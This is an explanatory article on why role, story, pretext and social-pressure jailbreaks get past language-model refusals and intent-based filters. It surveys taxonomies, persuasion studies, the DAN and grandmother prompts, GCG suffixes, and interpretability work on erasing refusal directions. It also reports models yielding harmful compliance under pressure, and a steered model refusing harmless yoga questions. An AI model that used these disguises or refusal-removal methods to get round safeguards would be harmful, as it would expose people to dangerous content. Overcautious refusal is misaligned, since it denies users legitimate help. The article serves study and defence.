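# Why scenario-camouflage jailbreaks work and where intent-based safety filters fail to catch them

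## What is a scenario-camouflage jailbreak?

A scenario-camouflage jailbreak is a request for harmful help presented as part of a role, a story, a hypothetical or a professional need, so that a language model answers what it would refuse if asked plainly. A jailbreak is any way of prompting a model that gets it past its developer's restrictions. In *Explained*, a November 2026 Business Standard article, Kumari gives the example of a user who tells the model to act as a fictional character, a researcher or a cybersecurity expert not bound by the usual restrictions. Such a message uses ordinary language, and a person reading it could usually tell what the user would gain from an answer.

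Why a change of setting should matter at all depends on how a model comes to refuse in the first place.

### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a stretch of text, it computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. This produces a base model, which contains a broad range of information but does not reliably answer questions.

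*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, supplied the name George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

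Developers call this further training post-training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good answers, which shifts its predictions, token by token, towards similar answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. According to Lambert, RLHF works on whole answers rather than single tokens, and it also gives the model negative examples, which show it types of answer to avoid.

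Safety training applies these methods to harmful requests, for which the preferred answer is a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) observed that the resulting refusals often begin with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". The model learns to refuse by generalising from examples, not from an explicit list of forbidden goals, so it can fail to refuse a harmful request that looks different enough from those examples. As Kumari puts it, safety training may not cover every way a user can frame a request.

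A chat model still only continues text, so software must first turn the conversation into a single string, using a fixed format called the chat template. The template inserts special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends and whether it is the system message (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), a user turn or an assistant turn. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes what follows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these tokens as carrying structural rather than linguistic meaning. Their form varies by model family. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists different turn markers for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, and the Gemma template has no system role.

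Assistant-start tokens are the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests less reliably when these tokens were removed, so at least part of the learned refusal depends on that position in the prompt. A user who camouflages a request leaves this formatting unchanged, since the whole scenario sits in the user's turn, where ordinary text normally appears.

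### Filters around the model

Most commercial services supplement the model's own refusals with filters. An input filter can block a request before the model answers it, and an output filter can block an answer before the user sees it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes such filters as typically either trained classifiers or language models tuned on safety data. Some input filters match words, while intent-based filters are designed to detect what the user wants to achieve. Detecting intent is harder than matching words, and a jailbreak's disguise is meant to make that detection fail.

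The two positions can be combined. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company first ran separate classifiers on requests and answers, then replaced them with one that reads each answer together with its request. In the newer system, a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic using the model's internal activations and passes only suspicious exchanges on for closer inspection. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring in addition to the classifiers. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls such layering defence-in-depth. It is far from universal, though. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) points out that models people run on their own machines lack the moderation and abuse detection of hosted services, so their only safeguards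 are their training and any wrapper the operator installs.

Because models can have several layers of safeguards, people disagree about what a jailbreak has to defeat. In June 2026, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as evidence of a Fable 5 jailbreak and claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, since a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means and partly about how useful the answers were. This is a reason to distinguish a model that stops refusing, but may still provide nothing useful, from harmful compliance, in which the answer supplies the harmful content the user asked for.

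### A fixed goal under a changed framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, give the idea of a disguise a compact notation. They write a prompt as

$$X = S(G, F)$$

where X is the full text that the user sends, G is the goal, F is the framing, and S stands for whatever process composes the two into one message. The goal is what the request would obtain if the model answered it, whatever its wording. The framing is the role, story, hypothesis or stated reason that surrounds it. Scenario camouflage holds G fixed and changes F until a refusal turns into an answer. Farzam and colleagues use the same two symbols to model the choice between complying and refusing, and to build a detector called FrameShield.

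For example, G could be a set of usable instructions for some dangerous act. If the user asks plainly, X is a single sentence that requests the instructions; Farzam and colleagues call this the "null framing". In a story version, the user asks for a thriller scene in which one character explains the act to another. In a professional version, the user claims to train staff to recognise the act and asks for the explanation as course material. The three messages look very different, but if the model answers each of them in full, the user gets the same instructions.

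The words "in full" matter because a model can write the thriller scene so that the character only alludes to the act and the reader learns nothing usable. The user then gets a scene but doesn't achieve the goal, even though the model did not refuse. A novelist who wanted only the scene would have sent a very similar message with a different G. Novelists and trainers send such requests sincerely, so a fictional or professional frame does not prove that a request is an attack.

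To study goal and framing separately, Farzam and colleagues built a prompt collection called GoalFrameBench. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts in two ways, keeping the goal but inventing new framings, and keeping the framing but swapping in new goals. With the bare requests added, the collection holds 6,269 prompts. In one abbreviated example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams becomes a film script whose main character does the cheating. Another makes the model a trusted adviser to a close friend and asks for a response on how to proceed that does not explicitly mention bribery or corruption. The prompt itself uses both words.

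The notation separates goal and framing more cleanly than real prompts do. Farzam and colleagues concede that the two are not fully independent, since some goals and framings don't combine into a coherent prompt. They also know which goal and framing went into each prompt only because they controlled the writing, whereas a deployed filter receives only X.

The word "framing" is also imprecise. Farzam and colleagues take it from psychology, where the standard example is describing the same treatment outcome as 90% survival or 10% mortality. A pretext, however, usually adds a claim, such as that the person asking trains security staff, and if the claim were true it might be a good reason to answer. A model that takes the stated reason into account is therefore responding to more than a change of tone. In an honest conversation it should do so, at least for dual-use help, meaning help that serves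 both legitimate and harmful purposes.

### How it differs from other attacks

Kumari's article lists disguised requests, coded language, specially crafted strings and other methods of getting an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. These methods alter different parts of the message, so a defence against one may not work against another.

Scenario camouflage uses ordinary, readable text, unlike encoding attacks. In an encoding attack, the user writes the request in a cipher, with odd spellings or with substituted letters, and relies on the model to decode what a filter cannot. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts these attacks in their own family, separate from the one for impersonation and fictional scenarios.

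Optimised strings are text that an algorithm has searched for. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a suffix to the request and improves it token by token; *TERM* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defence, classes it as a white-box attack, one that requires access to the model's internals. The suffixes tend to be gibberish, and there is a standard measure of how strange a text is, its perplexity:

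$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the text x, and P is the probability a reference model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means, roughly, that predicting each token was as hard as picking from 1,000 equally likely ones. Pratap and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings scored above that. GCG suffixes are also fragile. In published results on one defence, randomly changing about a tenth of the characters reduced their success rate to below 1%.

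Pratap and colleagues contrast these with what they call semantic jailbreaks. A semantic jailbreak must be fluent text with perplexity in the normal range, and it must contain no short run of tokens whose removal would neutralise it, because the harmful part is the prompt's meaning. The researchers collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them against six open-weight models behind various defences. The perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 records. This result follows partly from the definition, which requires normal perplexity, but the prompts were already circulating publicly and nobody had tuned them to evade that filter. The category is broader than scenario camouflage and includes goals that a user splits over several harmless-looking turns, with or without a story around them.

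Machine-made and disguised prompts overlap more than this contrast implies. An automated method called PAIR uses one language model to revise a prompt repeatedly until another model complies. Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with the token-level attacks, but Farzam and colleagues treat it as a well-known case of changing the framing while keeping the goal. The second classification seems better here because a filter evaluates the finished text, and a fluent pretext reads the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

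Prompt injection differs from scenario camouflage in who the attacker is. In scenario camouflage, the user wants the harmful answer and gives the model the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or some other document, and the model reads them while working for a user who may be innocent. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety, gives prompt injection a separate benchmark in its public tracker of model risks. The results, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, ranged from 2.3% of attempts for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open-weight Nvidia model, with up to 15 attacks allowed. These figures don't measure disguised requests from users.

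The technique is distinctive because it requires so little. The attacker only has to be able to describe a situation, without any software or access to the model's weights, and the request can stay readable throughout. Optimised suffixes can also be easy to reuse, since some transfer from one model to another, as *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) notes, but someone has to compute them first.

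### The early prompts

One famous example appeared soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when users began sharing a persona (a character that the model is told to adopt) called "Do Anything Now", or DAN. *Objective Matters* (2026) describes DAN as a fictional figure that claims unrestricted capabilities. In 2023 a gentler variant spread, in which the user asked the model to play a grandmother and tell forbidden technical material as a bedtime story. Researchers still use DAN as a baseline, and *Objective Matters* includes it among five fixed, low-effort attacks. Refusing the old wording is only a weak test of a model, because the text has been public for years and the developer could have trained on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that harmful outputs had become harder to elicit, but that users could still sometimes get them by rephrasing the request.

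## What forms does the disguise take?

DAN and the grandmother prompt both give the model a character to play. Other prompts leave the model's identity alone, so it helps to sort disguises by what they change: who is speaking, whether the answer is set in the real world or an imagined one, the user's stated reason for asking, or what the model is supposed to produce. Many prompts change more than one of these, which is partly why published classifications disagree.

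### Who is speaking

People often give models personas for legitimate reasons. A company gives its support assistant a name and personality, a language learner asks the model to play a waiter, and someone preparing for a job interview asks it to play a difficult interviewer. A disguised request uses a persona to get the model to apply the character's standards instead of its own. The character would answer a question that the assistant would refuse, so playing the character well seems to require answering.

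A defender can see that a message assigns the model an identity, but this is weak evidence of an attack. The traits that the user gives the persona are better evidence. A waiter persona needs a menu and a polite manner, whereas DAN's main trait is having no restrictions, which honest users seldom need. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. Role play was the most frequent component of combined attacks, with 331 occurrences. In 240 of these, the students used a "virtual AI", an imaginary AI system, rather than a human character. A filter can look for signs of such a system, but it has much less to look for when the persona is a chemistry teacher.

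### Which world the answer belongs to

Stories, hypotheticals, games and simulations place the answer in an imagined situation instead of the user's real one. Novelists, game designers and ethics teachers constantly need answers framed this way, and programmers ask models to imitate a computer terminal.

The disguise can change the judgement of whether an answer has any effect outside the fiction. *SoK*, a systematisation of knowledge about prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), lists a "consequence-free sandbox" among its forms of simulation. The disguise can also change the judgement of which norms apply. *SoK* reproduces a test prompt set on an alien planet where sharing personal data is normal. This setting makes handing over the data acceptable within the fiction, without pretending that the data are harmless.

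Neither change makes working instructions less usable, so a defender can compare the detail the user requests with the detail the fiction needs. A thriller scene rarely depends on exact quantities, but some novelists do care about accuracy, so this is a weak signal. A bare hypothetical offers even less to compare, because it may consist of little more than the word "suppose".

### Why the user is asking

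A pretext adds a claim about the user's purpose, such as education, research or authorised testing, without asking the model to play a role or imagine a different world. Toxicology lecturers, content moderators and penetration testers (people an organisation hires to attack its own systems) make such claims truthfully. The claim is relevant to how likely the answer is to cause harm and whether the user has a good reason to have it.

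A defender who sees only the message can check only whether the stated reason fits the request. For example, a lecturer explaining a class of attack doesn't usually need a working attack on a named company. The defender needs outside information to learn whether the lecturer exists, so Damianakis and Psounis list verifying authority outside the prompt as a countermeasure.

Giarrusso and colleagues call this form "benign context framing". It presents requests as academic research, sociological analysis or a controlled experiment, with games as a variant. In the Italian challenge, it was the technique that students most often used on its own, and 36 of the 48 did so. It was also the only technique that appeared in at least one successful attack on each of the nine tasks.

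### What the model is to produce

The user can also ask for a script, a report or a game component that contains the harmful material. Screenwriters, analysts and developers request such things every day. This disguise leads the model to treat its output as ordinary writing or software instead of instructions for a person to follow.

When a user disguises a request by changing the product they ask for, they often also set it in a fictional world, as in the film script about exam cheating from GoalFrameBench. But they can also ask for a report that is entirely about the real world, and may give no reason for wanting it. The defender's best evidence is the product itself, which shows whether the harmful content is there in usable form, but it exists only once the model has started writing.

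Existing classifications place this form in different categories. Giarrusso and colleagues put requests for code or other technical artefacts that indirectly accomplish a harmful objective under "cognitive overload", along with distractor tasks and overlong prompts. Damianakis and Psounis divide it among several classes. They offer three alternatives for an older scheme's entry on switching genres, depending on whether the prompt asks for a composition, puts the request itself into verse or another genre, or dictates the style of the response.

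### Where the taxonomies disagree

Giarrusso and colleagues group jailbreaks by the main mechanism that gets a prompt past the safeguards. Their seven families are impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding, goal conflict and data poisoning. The impersonation family includes personas, invented worlds and research pretexts. Each of these generally makes the request look less risky or gives the model a context in which its rules seem looser.

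Damianakis and Psounis instead ask which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make the model comply if the request itself stays fixed. In their simplified account, a model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within its situation, and chooses a form of response. Each of these six decisions depends on a different part of the text, and each part defines a class of attack. Scenario framing replaces the situation, meaning the world or role in which the model judges whether to comply. Its techniques are personas, simulations, fiction and hypotheticals, and games. The six decisions describe behaviour, and Damianakis and Psounis do not claim to have found corresponding steps inside a model.

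Under this scheme, a research pretext counts as social engineering rather than scenario framing, because it gives the model a reason to comply. Scenario framing covers fictional worlds and personas given to the model, while social engineering covers real-world purposes and roles the user claims. A user who writes "you are a security expert" is therefore using scenario framing, and one who writes "I am a security expert" is using social engineering, though the two sentences may differ by little more than a pronoun.

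The schemes also classify other familiar cases differently. Giarrusso and colleagues put claims that the model is running in a "developer" or administrator mode in a separate family, privilege escalation, while Damianakis and Psounis treat a special mode as a kind of persona. Giarrusso and colleagues describe DAN as fictional framing combined with goal conflict, but Damianakis and Psounis's newer scheme classifies it as the persona of an unrestricted AI. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review that now covers 272 studies, uses a third scheme. It groups academic framing, narratives and hypotheticals as "intent concealment" but lists susceptibility to role play separately, among the behavioural weaknesses that attacks exploit.

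Some of this follows from the scope of the atlas. Damianakis and Psounis classify prompt injection, which they define as requiring an existing instruction to override. They exclude collections made up purely of jailbreaks, and they note that the grandmother prompt has no instruction to override when it is sent to a model with no system message. Their atlas includes personas and stories because injections use them too. Their counts describe injections, so they can't establish how common each disguise is among people typing into a chatbot.

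Categories overlap even within one scheme, because a single prompt can fit several of them. In the atlas, the grandmother appeal counts as both a persona and a bid for sympathy. Among the 4,663 benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, roughly 630 contained scenario framing, and 482 of those also contained social engineering. However, about 550 of the 630 came from one benchmark, BrowseSafe, so that overlap is less general than it looks. Most conversations in the Italian challenge also received more than one label, and Hong and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap so that one dominant label does not hide a combination.

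Damianakis and Psounis handle combinations by labelling short stretches of text instead of whole prompts. A language model did the labelling, and one of the researchers labelled 300 records without seeing its answers. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.97 out of 1 for classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques. That researcher had helped write the labelling rules, so outsiders might not apply them as consistently.

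The choice of boundary matters most for defence. Damianakis and Psounis propose countering scenario framing with limits on personas and "frame-invariant" training, which would teach a model to judge a request the same way in any setting. Applied to pretexts, that training would also teach the model to ignore a nurse who truthfully explains why she is asking about overdoses. This is a good argument for keeping fiction and stated reasons apart, at least when designing safeguards. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that merging the two classes would still make sense, although the distinction would be lost.

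Even an imperfect taxonomy can also help a detector. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% of the attempts unaided and 78.0% with the taxonomy in its instructions. It was much worse at naming the techniques. In a separate test on the fuller conversations, it found on average only 22% of the technique families that human annotators had marked, and 26% with the taxonomy. All 91 conversations were attacks, so the experiment didn't measure how often the detector would flag honest role-plays.

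### Social pressure

The two datasets seem to differ on how much attackers rely on stories. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the Italian conversations, and persuasion in about 18%. In a contest where people tried to inject instructions into a defended email assistant, Damianakis and Psounis found scenario framing in only 4% of a sample of 4,000 templates and social engineering in 67%. The settings differ, and so do the definitions, since one scheme counts a research pretext as a scenario and the other counts it as persuasion or social engineering. Still, the contest shows that attackers can use social engineering on a model without inventing a scenario.

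Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs tested such pressure directly in *Call Me A Jerk*. For each of seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, they wrote pairs of prompts, one with a persuasive cue and a control without it. The prompts asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied 33.3% of the time without the cue and 72.0% with it. Insulting a user who has asked for it does little harm, so part of this result is about politeness more than safety.

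In May 2026, the group published a more demanding version, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They dropped the insults and tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked for help making six regulated substances, each from a different pharmacological category. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

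| Principle | Cue | 2025: insult request, GPT-4o mini | 2026: regulated substances, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A recognised expert is behind the request | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already granted a smaller request | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
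| Scarcity | Time is short | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | Others already do this | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | The person asking is close to the one answering | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

The rows aren't a ranking of the tactics, because each principle had its own control prompt. Compliance with those controls ranged from 19% to 57% in the later study, so the surrounding wording made a large difference before anyone applied pressure. Commitment shows the biggest increase, but in the published example its control is also the least closely matched. The persuasive version includes an earlier exchange in which the model answers an easier question, while the control is only the request. Some of the increase could come from having a compliant answer already in the conversation.

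The general effect is better supported. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that the odds of compliance more than doubled, which is a slight overstatement. The pooled rates give an increase to about 1.9 times the odds, or 1.45 times the rate.

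Two features of the study's design limit what its percentages show about safety. The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied in a pilot, so the study measures how pressure affects borderline requests. Pressure might have no effect on requests that models always refuse. The scoring also separated full answers from partial ones that withheld details such as quantities or temperatures. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, describes the headline rates as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests they include partial answers. If so, the rate of harmful compliance was lower. A language model did the scoring, and two human raters who checked a sample of 70 conversations agreed with it fairly well (a correlation of about 0.73).

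The increase fell from almost 40 percentage points in the first study to 16 in the second. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to the earlier model, which was smaller and did no explicit reasoning, and to the easier request. The model, request, controls and scoring all changed between the studies, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of reasoning. Reasoning may help, since the models' written reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, for instance that the user was trying to flatter the model. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model notices it is under pressure. They also said that citing a survey of people made models more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect.

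Social pressure and fiction are easy to confuse here because the Wharton prompts often contain both. In four of the seven published examples, the persuasive prompt and its control both assign the model the role of a chemistry student, so the role can't explain the difference between them. In one of these pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% when the person asking was a stranger to 66% when it was the student's sister, though both people were fictional and the scene was otherwise the same.

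A fictional frame allows the answer to be interpreted innocently, as dialogue or a move in a game. A sister's request does not, since a drug recipe is still a recipe when a relative wants it. Pressure affects the model's willingness to help the person, while fiction changes what the help appears to be. A defender can therefore often ignore flattery or a deadline and judge the rest of the request without harming an honest user, but ignoring the story in a novelist's request would discard what the novelist wanted help with.

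The table lists each form with the judgement it tries to alter and the honest request it resembles.

| Form | Judgement it tries to alter | Legitimate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Whose standards the answer should meet | Customer-service characters, language practice, mock interviews |
| Fiction, hypothetical, game or simulation | Whether the answer has real effects, and which norms apply | Novels, thought experiments, game design, software emulation |
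| Pretext | How likely harm is, and whether the user has a good reason to ask | Teaching, research, authorised security testing |
| Change of product | What kind of thing the answer is | Screenwriting, professional reports, software development |
| Social pressure | Whether to go along with this person | Courtesy, genuine deadlines, real expertise |

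## Why does a plainly malicious request trigger a refusal?

Tracing a plainly malicious request from the training data to the first word of the reply helps show what a disguise interferes with.

### From training examples to the first word

Safety training gives the model refusals to imitate. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) applied the published Tülu 3 recipe to 150 small models. The recipe includes three public collections of safety examples in the instruction-tuning data, followed by a round of preference training.

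"Imitate" has a precise meaning here. If x is the formatted request and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the refusal, training adjusts the model to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model at first gives the refusal's opening token a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the token adds only about 0.1. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training defence, includes a term of this kind, with text such as "I'm sorry" as the target.

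The formula rewards refusal text after requests like those in the data, but no term in it refers to harm. The model can therefore rely on any feature that distinguishes these requests from ordinary ones. That feature could be the request's goal, but it could also be its tone or a single alarming word.

After the finished model processes a request, its internal state at the last assistant-start token sets the probability of each possible first token of its answer. If the request is plainly malicious, most of the probability goes to the usual openings of a refusal. Each later token depends on those already written, so a reply that begins with "I can't help" tends to continue as a refusal. The outcome still depends on chance, and in twelve 1-billion-parameter models that Chang and colleagues examined closely, about 26% of sampled replies to plain harmful requests were not refusals.

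### A direction in the model's internal states

A model keeps a long list of numbers for each token it reads, and every layer of the network adds to those numbers. Researchers call the list at a given layer the token's state, or activation. They can treat each list as a point in space, and subtracting one point from another gives a direction.

To find a direction related to refusal, researchers run the model on a set H of harmful requests and a set B of harmless ones. They average the states for each set and subtract:

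$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} x_j$$

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic works the same way with two. Suppose two harmful requests have the states (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average (5, 5), and two harmless requests have the states (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8).

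Multiplying each number in a new state by the matching number in this direction, then adding the results, gives how far along the direction the state lies. A state of (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The harmless average scores 2.0 and the harmful average 7.0, so the new request falls just on the harmful side of the midpoint, 4.5. Researchers can also move a state by adding r to it, which turns the harmless state (1, 2) into (4, 6), the same state as one of the harmful requests.

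The direction r includes every average difference between the two sets, even differences in vocabulary or punctuation that have nothing to do with harm. It is therefore only a candidate until someone changes it and observes what the model does.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at each layer and each assistant-start token. For each model, they then selected the resulting candidate direction that best controlled refusal on further requests. Erasing that direction from the models' states stopped them from refusing most of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list yoga's health benefits on the ground that yoga could be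 dangerous.

Both interventions require access to the model's internals, so a user of a hosted chatbot can't perform them. They matter here because they suggest that something fairly simple controls whether these models refuse.

### One direction or several?

Researchers have since questioned whether the control is that simple. They compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

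Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of by averaging. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without disturbing its answers to harmless ones. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, they found cones of directions that met both conditions, where any mixture of a few basic directions also worked. They also found directions that controlled refusal independently, so intervening on one left the other largely unaffected.

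*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, including refusals on safety grounds and replies that a request is incomplete or that the model lacks some ability. The corresponding activation directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. With the safety direction erased, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories.

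These findings are compatible with the 2024 result, because a single direction can be enough to control refusal from outside even if the model also computes other things when it refuses. The direction is also specific to each trained model. When Chang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data from different random starting points, their refusal directions were almost perpendicular. But after a rotation to align two models' internal spaces, a direction from one usually suppressed refusal in the other.

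Post-training seems to have built most of the refusal direction in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined the model's published checkpoints from throughout training. A simple classifier could already recognise moral content in the model's states early in pre-training, but the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model. Erasing the direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero and changed the model's accuracy at moral judgements by only two percentage points. Refusal was less separable from moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing refusal also reduced that accuracy from 75% to 60%.

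### Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal after it

Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests, which the models generally refused, with harmless ones, which they generally answered. The resulting direction could therefore represent harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by examining the model's states at the last token of the user's request and at the last assistant-start token. A token's state can draw only on that token and those before it, so both states can reflect the whole request, but only the second can also reflect the formatting that follows.

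One study started from the observation that models refuse harmful requests less often when the assistant-start tokens are missing. It measured this drop using requests from AdvBench, a standard test set.

| Model | Refusals with the tokens after the request | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

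The largest drop was 37 percentage points. The unfamiliar format alone might explain some of it, and most refusals remained. The result mainly justified a closer look at the two positions.

The clustering test did so. At each position and layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the states of harmful requests that the model had refused and of harmless requests that it had answered, which gave them two cluster centres. They then took the model's mistakes and calculated which centre each was closer to:

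$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Here h is the state for the request being tested, and each μ is a cluster centre. A positive score groups the request with the refused harmful ones. The test relies on the model's mistakes because a model that made none would refuse exactly the harmful requests, and both explanations would predict the same clusters.

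The model's states at the end of the request seemed to reflect what the user was asking for. Harmful requests that the model had answered mostly fell in the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused mostly fell in the harmless one. At the last assistant-start token, the pattern reversed, and the states reflected what the model was going to do.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, but adding either one to harmless requests could make a model refuse. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its most effective layer produced refusals in 94% of cases, and adding the refusal direction did so in 100%. (The harmfulness direction was much less effective at producing refusals in the other two models.) Refusal rates alone therefore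 couldn't show that the directions do different things.

The researchers designed a question-inversion test to distinguish perceiving harm from refusing. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. A model that perceives more harm should therefore agree instead of refusing. If the request is how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests like this, the models began to answer "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, the models generally kept answering "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

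The most natural interpretation is that the models use the harmfulness direction to judge the request, while the refusal direction pushes them towards refusing whatever the question is. The harmfulness direction also varies more by subject than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other risks, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. The model seems to represent different kinds of harm somewhat differently but refuse them in much the same way.

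### Newer and larger models

Zhao and colleagues tested three small open models and describe their result as an existence proof that might not hold for larger models. Several papers from 2026 have since checked parts of it.

Chua and colleagues found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, and extended their analysis to models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in later layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* also found only weak similarity between directions for harmfulness and for refusal-related behaviour, and concluded that the two are partially distinct. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions.

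The causal evidence has held up less consistently. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the inversion test, adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama-3.1-8B, an apparent 23% effect disappeared under a stricter version of the test that used pushes of matched size and a random direction for comparison.

Chang and colleagues raise a more basic problem. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, as Zhao and colleagues had, in 75 separately pre-trained small models. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained 97% to 99% of the variation along the direction, so the direction largely tracked how the request ended, not whether it was harmful. This is probably because 84% of the harmful examples ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

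The models in that experiment have only 1 billion parameters, so the larger ones may not share the flaw. Sentence endings also can't easily explain why adding the direction changes a model's answer to a question about harm. The clustering test is more vulnerable to this objection because it relies only on where the states lie. The separation between harmfulness and refusal is well supported across open models, but exactly where they encode harmfulness is less certain. Outside researchers can't run these tests on the leading commercial models, whose internal states are not public.

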